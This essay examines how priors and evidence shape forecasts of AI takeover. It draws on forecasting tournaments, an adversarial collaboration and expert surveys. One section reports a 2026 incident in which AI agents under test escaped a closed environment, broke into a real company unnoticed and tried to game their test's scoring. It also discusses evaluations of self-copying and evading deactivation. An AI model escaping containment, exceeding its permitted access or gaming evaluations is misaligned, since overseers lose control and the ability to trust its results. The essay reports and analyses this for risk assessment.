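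This shows that extraordinary evidence needn't look extraordinary, but not that every improbable claim is easy to establish. If someone said that a thorough shuffle had left the cards in perfect order by suit and number, we would suspect a trick or a joke. That order is as likely as any other, but people would falsely report it far more often than a particular jumbled one. If one report in a million were a joke of this kind, the likelihood ratio could be no more than about a million, which is far too small to overcome the improbability of a perfect order.

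A forecaster with a very low prior should ask how often the same evidence would appear if no takeover were coming. Raising an estimate from 0.001% to 10% requires evidence about 11,000 times more likely to appear if a takeover is coming than if it isn't. People also write persuasive essays about disasters that never happen, surely often enough that an essay can't be such strong evidence on its own. Repeated, independently checked observations of AI systems gaining control and keeping it despite determined efforts to stop them could overcome even a prior that low, because they would be much harder to explain if takeover were impossible.

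## Finding out whether a disagreement comes from the prior

Two people can work through all these steps carefully and still reach estimates a hundredfold apart. They can't work out why from their final numbers alone, because either different priors or different readings of the evidence could produce the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's project with 22 forecasters, which ran from April to May 2023, was an unusually thorough attempt to find the cause.

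### The project and its results

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All had taken part in the institute's 2022 tournament, where each put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates.

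The sceptics read essays that made the case for worry, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and find cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

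| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The median worried participant's odds were 333 times the median sceptic's at the start and about 208 times at the end. The arguments may have had little to do with this change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. One had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, which doesn't indicate less worry about losing control.

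The medians also make the groups look more separate than they were. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried participants was 2.4%.

### Whether the groups misunderstood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might have failed to understand each other's arguments, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or held different views of the world that went beyond AI.

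Misunderstanding seems the least likely explanation for the disagreement. When the institute asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Both reported, for example, that sceptics think it is very hard to kill everyone and that worried people think nobody knows how to align a highly capable system.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one part of their report and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can summarise an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

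It isn't unusual for a project like this to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried this kind of collaboration whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. So if two people still disagree at the end, that doesn't show they have different priors.

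### What a finding is worth

To test whether the groups differed mainly about the near future, the institute collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The institute then calculated what their estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be if the answer was no.

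It ranked the questions by their "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. A question has a high value only if the outcome is uncertain and the possible answers would lead to clearly different estimates. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would be worth about 2% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The worried group's highest-ranked questions had about this value.

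A very low prior limits how much any finding can be expected to teach. To be consistent, a person's estimates have to satisfy

current estimate = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI takeover at 0.1%, and a particular finding would raise that estimate to 1%. To be consistent, they can give the finding at most a 10% chance of happening, and the full 10% only if not seeing it would lower their estimate to zero. If they gave it a 20% chance, their current estimate would have to be at least 0.2%, which is 20% of 1%.

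Sceptics can still be open-minded. A surprise could change their estimate enormously, but they can't expect one without contradicting that estimate. By the institute's measure, knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth about 70 times as much to someone who gives it a 25% chance as to someone who gives it a 0.1% chance, because the second person is already nearly sure of the answer.

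Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also measured each question as a share of the most that the person could learn. The best question scored about 10% for the median sceptic and about 5% for the median worried participant. After adjusting for the sceptics' low starting point, their best questions were at least as informative as the other group's.

### The cruxes

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the questions. The starting medians were 0.10% for sceptics and 25% for worried participants. Medians in the same row may come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other.

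| What might happen by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Worried group's chance of it | Worried group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
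| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% |

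The question about a technology able to kill everyone comes closest to testing a general belief about how easily the world could be destroyed. It doesn't mention AI, yet a yes would raise the median sceptic's odds of an AI catastrophe more than sevenfold. Many sceptics thought extinction was unlikely because killing everyone is so hard, and a yes would weaken that reason. The median worried participant's estimate wouldn't change. This suggests that a belief in human resilience was keeping the sceptics' estimates low, although their response also depends on how much they trust other superforecasters.

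The finding about copying and evading deactivation reduced the expected disagreement more than any other. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report this finding. A yes would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about 10 and leave the median worried participant's unchanged, so the ratio between their odds would fall from 333 to 33. Nearly all the sceptics thought a yes would be a bad sign, but the worried participants were divided. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

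However, the sceptics thought a yes was very unlikely, so most of the expected agreement comes from a no, which would make the worried group less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic, Blake, whose estimate is 0.20%, and a worried participant, Yael, whose estimate is 22.9%. The gap between them starts at 22.7 percentage points and would grow to about 30 after a yes or shrink to about 19 after a no. On average, the answer would close about 5% of the gap.

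No single question explained most of the disagreement. Perhaps the participants missed the best questions, or perhaps events before 2030 can't reveal much about the decades that follow. The institute also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any one surprise would.

### Evidence against a purely prior-based explanation

The groups' median forecasts don't fit the idea that they disagree only about whether humanity is easy to destroy. If that were their only disagreement, they should disagree about equally over every way AI might destroy humanity, and the gap shouldn't shrink much over longer periods.

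| Outcome | Sceptics | Worried participants | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% | about 680 |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| At least one of the same set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

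The wider set of outcomes covers extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, whether AI causes these by itself or people misuse it. The groups nearly agree on how likely these outcomes are over 1,000 years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe on this timescale. One sceptic told the institute, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

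This result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the wider set includes outcomes that nearly everyone would survive. Someone could consistently think humanity is almost impossible to wipe out but quite easy to make miserable.

The difference between the top two rows is harder to explain by a belief in human resilience, because terrorists using AI would have to reach the last survivors, just as an AI acting by itself would. Yet the groups' odds differ by a factor of 17 when people misuse AI and about 680 when AI acts intentionally. A general belief about resilience might explain much of the smaller gap, but the rest of the disagreement seems to come from beliefs about AI itself, such as whether it will intend to kill people and how capable it will be. Similarly, specialists in the 2022 tournament gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other extinction risks too, but the difference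 was much larger for AI.

The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045. Three sceptics said it would never happen. Yet both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for worried participants.

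The sceptics said they expected such a long delay because people might still have to do the last few per cent of tasks, robots might improve more slowly than software, and societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic thought there was about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median worried participant.

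These dates are also only a rough guide to beliefs about takeover, because some participants thought displacement might be good. The difference could still come from a prior, but one about how fast the world changes rather than how easily something could destroy it.

### Different views of the world

Rosenberg and colleagues found differences that went beyond AI, including the sceptics' expectation of slow change and the worried group's comparison with animal extinctions. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The extraordinary claim might be that AI will kill everyone when humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will go on surviving alongside AI that is much cleverer than they are.

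Sceptics also tended to describe a long chain of failures that would have to happen for humanity to go extinct, while the worried participants described a long chain of successes needed for survival. One participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Each group thought its full chain was unlikely, so its choice of default had much the same effect as a prior.

The sceptics also trusted arguments with many steps less than the worried group did, because they thought the world was too complicated for such arguments to predict the future reliably. Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 at 5%, but such a solution would lower the median worried participant's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged.

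This is a difference in likelihood ratios rather than priors. If Anna thinks a convincing argument for takeover is 20 times as likely to exist if its conclusion is true as if it is false, and Boris thinks it is only twice as likely, their odds will differ by a factor of ten after they hear one, even if they start with the same prior. The worldview evidence therefore supports both explanations. The project can't show how much each contributes, because Rosenberg and colleagues drew that evidence from participants' comments and didn't measure anyone's prior separately.

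### How far to trust the results

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much forecasters in general disagree. With 11 people in each group, one or two of them can determine the median, and many of the cruxes could have ranked differently by chance.

People may also not know how they would respond to future evidence. In quick forecasts, the median worried participant said that two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise their estimate to 37%. When the institute asked them to think about a similar question for about an hour, the median was 17%, below where they had started. Worried participants tended to say that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but some lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had started paying attention.

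Social influence is another possible cause of the disagreement. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not update if alignment researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence. That would be reasonable, but people may also copy their peers to fit in, and the project couldn't separate these motives. If most of someone's confidence comes from their colleagues, neither their prior nor their likelihood ratios fully explain it.

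### A procedure for two people who disagree

Two people who disagree about AI takeover should start by agreeing on what they are estimating and by what date. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk into those over definitions, facts, causes and morals. Someone who counts a peaceful transfer of power to AI as takeover will give a higher estimate than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same future.

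They should then write down their estimates for other hazards before seeing each other's answers. Suppose Anna and Boris do this, and also estimate what they would believe about takeover if they had never heard the argument that capable AI systems tend to seek power.

| By 2100 | Anna | Boris | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered disease causes extinction | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20 |
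| AI takeover, counting everything they know | 20% | 0.2% | 125 |
| AI takeover, leaving out the argument about seeking power | 4% | 0.2% | 21 |

The argument multiplies Anna's odds by 6 and doesn't change Boris's. Without it, their odds would still differ by a factor of about 21, close to the gap for the other hazards. Their disagreement therefore seems to come partly from the argument and partly from different general beliefs about how fragile the world is, which account for a factor of about 20. If Anna and Boris had agreed about disease and nuclear war, the factor of 21 would more likely come from something specific to AI, such as whether they compare it with tools or with a rival species.

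They should leave out the possibility that AI makes the other hazards worse, because otherwise a single belief about AI could affect every row. They should also include a hazard that could subjugate people without killing them, such as a permanent world dictatorship.

Next, they should exchange conditional forecasts. For each possible finding, each person states how likely it is and how likely they would consider takeover if it occurred and if it didn't. People often get these numbers wrong without noticing, so they can check them with the formula for the current estimate. Dividing the odds of takeover after the finding by the odds before it gives each person's likelihood ratio.

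The forecasts of two of the institute's participants show how useful this can be, although they were for existential catastrophe rather than takeover. A sceptic with the alias Flint put the probability at 1.1% and would have raised it to 1.3% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Riley, a worried participant, would have gone from 30% to 35%. The implied likelihood ratios are about 1.2 and 1.3, so the two nearly agreed about how much the finding should change the odds. But Riley's odds were almost 40 times Flint's, and would still have been about 40 times as high after the finding. They did disagree about how likely the finding was, which Flint put at 1% and Riley at 55%, so learning whether evaluators made it would at least show whose expectations about AI had been better.

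People who disagree about whether something will happen may also disagree about what it would be evidence for, so it helps to compare their likelihood ratios first. The institute asked about global economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median worried participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. But ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming, and others as evidence that people could control powerful AI.

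People should also describe each finding in detail. If someone only asks whether an AI will "resist being shut down", a worried person may imagine a system defying governments, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless program that technically meets the definition. They would then report different likelihood ratios even if they would respond identically to the same event.

The hardest part is imagining not having heard an argument. Someone who has believed for ten years that capable systems seek power may no longer know what they would think without that belief. They can instead ask how far their estimate would fall if somebody refuted the argument, but the refutation would itself be evidence and might lower the estimate below the original prior. Anna's 4% is therefore a rough guess. If it should be 2% or 8%, the part of the gap that comes from the prior would be a factor of about 10 or 43 instead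 of 21.

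## Testing a prior against what has happened

Forecasters usually test a probability by setting a deadline and waiting to see what happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this works badly for a forecast that everyone will die, since nobody would be alive to score it if it came true.

Human survival would also be weak evidence about the risk. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI could kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. If the chance is 10%, people have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and if it is 0.01%, they have a 99.99% chance. Survival would favour the lower figure by only about 1.1 to 1.

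Forecasters can still test a prior by checking the other things it leads them to expect. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly and is hard to destroy will probably also expect AI to improve slowly, few AI systems to act without permission, and people to contain the ones that do. By late 2026, there was some evidence about each of these expectations.

### The record of the 2022 tournament

The most useful forecasting record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the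 medians were 2.1% and 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

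| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The median superforecaster had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030.

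If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models caused all four, so the real ratio could be little more than the 3.7 to 1 for the Olympiad alone. The specialists didn't predict these results well either, giving them an average probability of about 25%.

The Olympiad gold may also show less than it seems to. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five problems the systems solved, out of six, were no harder than problems AI could already solve. That is a good reason not to treat July 2025 as a sudden leap. But it doesn't make the 2022 forecasts look any better, because it implies that AI could solve problems of this difficulty even earlier.

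Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for that year were fairly close. Respondents expected a top score of 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was about 20 percentage points too low.

AI nearly reached the level predicted in a more recent forecast months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May of that year. Respondents predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert and superforecaster expected about 3.5 hours. A new model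 reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, he says that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous group of mathematical questions, that year. He adds that some experts don't think forecasts about AI are unusually bad. Still, the errors tend to be underestimates, and they have been largest in forecasts made several years ahead. That is a reason to distrust any low estimate of the chance of takeover that depends on AI improving slowly.

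### Whether accurate forecasters worry less

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between the tournament forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of several long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates if the sceptics' low estimates came from better judgement, or higher ones if worried people were better at seeing what was coming.

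Superforecasters and specialists were also about equally accurate overall, even though the specialists did better on AI. Specialists tended to expect more change in their own field, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate elsewhere. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

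Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. So the belief that the world usually changes slowly was a good guide to much of the tournament, but a poor guide to the questions about AI.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. That may be right, but an unbiased person who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet would give the same pattern of forecasts.

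It is also unclear how much an estimate of takeover should rise in response to faster AI progress. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase their estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to only about 0.13%.

Faster progress could matter more if it left people less time to prepare. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, its regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. If the same fivefold difference applied to the sceptics' 0.12%, their estimate would rise to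 about 0.6%. So the sceptics could have been badly wrong about the speed of AI and still have good reason to give a low estimate.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has said so, the result would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1.

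### Warning signs in late 2026

The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Several possible demonstrations involve AI gaining control or causing serious harm, and by late 2026 some had come much closer to happening than others.

| Warning sign | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | Partly met |
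| A developer shuts down a system because it was seeking power | Arguably met, depending on what counts as seeking power |
| An AI system changes the result of an election on its own initiative | Not met |
| AI causes a series of incidents that kill more and more people | Not met |

The closest thing to a demonstration came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a real AI company. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them so that they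 could game it.

This partly meets the conditions in the question about copying and evading deactivation. The agents acted outside their limits and gained access to other people's computers, but they didn't set themselves up somewhere beyond OpenAI's reach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has separately tested the skills models would need to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. Models have become much better at these, but the tests are simpler than the real world. A model that has most of these skills separately may still be unable to use them together against people trying to stop it.

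In the 2023 project, the median forecast that evaluators would report the full combination by 2030 was 1% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants. Such a report would therefore favour the worried group's expectations about AI by 25 to 1. If there is no report by then, that would favour the sceptics' expectations by only about 1.3 to 1.

Whether a developer has shut down a power-seeking system depends on how power-seeking is defined. The agents OpenAI stopped had taken access that nobody gave them, but they seem to have done so only to do well on a test. A sceptic could call this cheating rather than seeking power. A worried person could answer that it fits the theory, which predicts that systems will seek access and resources because these help with almost any goal. Two people who had both expected to change their minds after seeing "power-seeking" could therefore disagree about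 whether this case counts.

The other warning signs are easier to judge. People have misused AI to make political propaganda, but there is no well-established case of an AI system itself setting out to change an election and succeeding. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody. The expert panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so most of its members presumably thought no such event had happened yet.

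### What the break-in is evidence for

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can find a way out of an environment their developer believed was closed, coordinate in large numbers and break into a real company. It is also evidence that they will sometimes do so without permission. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, notes that the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know it was happening.

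Evidence of this kind can help someone choose a reference class. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is like a rival species, which would make the risk of takeover 10%, and an 80% chance that it is like a machine, which would make the risk negligible. Their prior for takeover is then 2%. If they think an incident like this is five times as likely if AI is like a rival species than if it is like a machine, the 20% rises to 56% and their estimate of takeover rises to 5.6%.

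A ratio of five may be too high. OpenAI had asked the agents to carry out cyberattacks, so an attack on the wrong target could be the failure of a dangerous tool rather than the behaviour of a rival. With a ratio of two, the estimate would rise only to about 3.3%.

The incident also tested how people respond. Insider.gr reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and that in September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke about slowing AI development. Governments may be slower to act. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the institute didn't count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

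None of this shows whether AI could overpower humanity. The agents were not trying to take control of the world, and they depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. Someone could become certain that AI agents will break rules and attack companies without changing their mind about whether armies, governments and eight billion people could stop them from taking over.

### Resilience or a worsening series

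People who think the world is hard to destroy can see the break-in as support for their view. The agents did limited damage, investigators found out what had happened, and developers had a reason to improve their defences before anyone built more capable systems. Other dangerous technologies have become safer in this way. Some forecasters on the panel wrote that they expected smaller incidents to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe.

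People who think the world is fragile can see the same incident as an early one in a worsening series, where every incident before the last would look contained. On their view, this one stayed small because the agents' abilities and aims were limited, and neither limit has to last. If later agents were more capable and wanted to avoid being switched off, their developer's failure to notice them straight away could be disastrous.

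Both views predict that people would contain the early incidents, so containment has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Whether a more serious incident follows is more informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of one within two years if developers are learning from their mistakes, and an 80% chance if the incidents are getting worse. Such an incident would favour the pessimistic view by about 2.7 to 1, while two years without one would favour the optimistic view by 3.5 to 1.

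The number of incidents companies disclose isn't a reliable measure of this, because after one company admits to a break-in, others check their own records, and reports can increase even if incidents haven't. Better measures would be how much harm each incident did, how long it took people to notice, and whether the same weakness caused another incident after the developer reported fixing it.

### Changes of mind

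A prior that keeps moving in one direction is probably wrong. A forecaster's current estimate should already average the estimates they might hold later, so they shouldn't be able to predict that they will raise it. If they raise it year after year, they probably started too low each time.

Asking the same people twice is the clearest way to look for this. In 264 cases, the Forecasting Research Institute compared an expert's or superforecaster's answers from the summer of 2025 with their answers nine months later. They were asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The average superforecaster went from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert from 7.86 to 8.06.

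Superforecasters raised their estimates more, which fits their record of underestimating AI. But a single rise doesn't establish a trend, and most people's answers hardly changed. The question was also about how large AI's impact would be, not whether it would be bad. About 70% of the superforecasters in the second survey expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

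Most other surveys ask different people each time, or ask about different outcomes.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
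| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 5% |

The two surveys of AI researchers come from a series by the organisation AI Impacts. The median doubled in about a year, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered long before the Hugging Face break-in, so their answers don't reflect any reaction to it.

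The spread within that survey is much larger than the change. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The median for the experts on the institute's 2026 panel was also lower than the median for the tournament's specialists four years earlier. The two groups were made up of different people, so this doesn't mean specialists have become less worried.

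Newer polls have the same limitation. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's questionnaire to 50 Nordic researchers. Three mathematics professors estimated a 60% to 80% chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Others called the risk low or said nobody knew enough to estimate it. We can't tell whether events changed anyone's mind without earlier answers from the same people.

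Some people say they have changed their views. In September 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Such a statement is some evidence, especially from someone who knows the field well. But people who become more worried have more reason to announce it than people who become slightly less worried, so a collection of these statements would exaggerate the trend.

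### A talk at Harvard

An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how an argument alone can change people's estimates. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI would cause extinction, then discussed objections with a moderator, Greg Kestin, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed anonymous surveys before and after the hour-long event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from around 50% to around 70%.

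The average moved less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them.

This pattern makes sense if the experts had heard the arguments before, since they had no reason to count them again. But the newcomers had started with estimates similar to everyone else's, and after the event the people who knew least tended to give the highest estimates. If the arguments deserved that much weight, people who already knew them should have started with higher estimates. The newcomers may have overreacted to the arguments they heard that evening, although the groups are too small to be sure.

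The audience also wasn't typical. People chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them put the risk at around 50% or more before it began. In the survey, they were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The study is good evidence that people's estimates can change within an hour, but it doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

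### Testing a method on past warnings

One way to test a method for setting priors is to apply it to old warnings without knowing how they turned out. Researchers could collect warnings about new technologies from several decades, remove the names and dates, and give each one to people who use different methods. Each person would estimate the chance that the harm would happen on the scale the warning described, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the outcomes.

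If 3 of 40 collected warnings came true, a method that gave every warning a 5% chance would fit the record about 370 times better than one that gave every warning 30%. Even a fairly small collection could therefore show that a method was badly wrong about warnings in general.

The collection would have to include warnings about lesser disasters. No warning about the end of the world has come true, so a method that rejected every such warning would get a perfect score on them. The collection would also have to include forgotten false alarms.

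The test would be hard to keep blind. Most educated people would recognise a warning about bacteria with tumour-virus genes, and an AI model has probably read about every case. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, casts doubt on claims that AI models have beaten superforecasters on questions with known answers, because information about the answers often leaks into such tests. Researchers could reduce the problem by using obscure cases, or AI models trained only on older texts.

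### Scoring forecasts of lesser disasters

Forecasters can also predict smaller AI disasters and find out within a few years whether they were right. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from these smaller losses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* republishes Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to extinction forecasts, but it also says that quantitative forecasts are generally good. Narayanan also advises the institute's expert panel.

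Some forecasts already differ enough for events to show which are more accurate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

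The institute's panel was much less worried. Its median answers imply about a 16% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Part of the difference comes from the MIT study's broader definition, and its risks surely overlap. Still, if no such event has happened by 2031, that will count against the MIT panel's way of judging risk.

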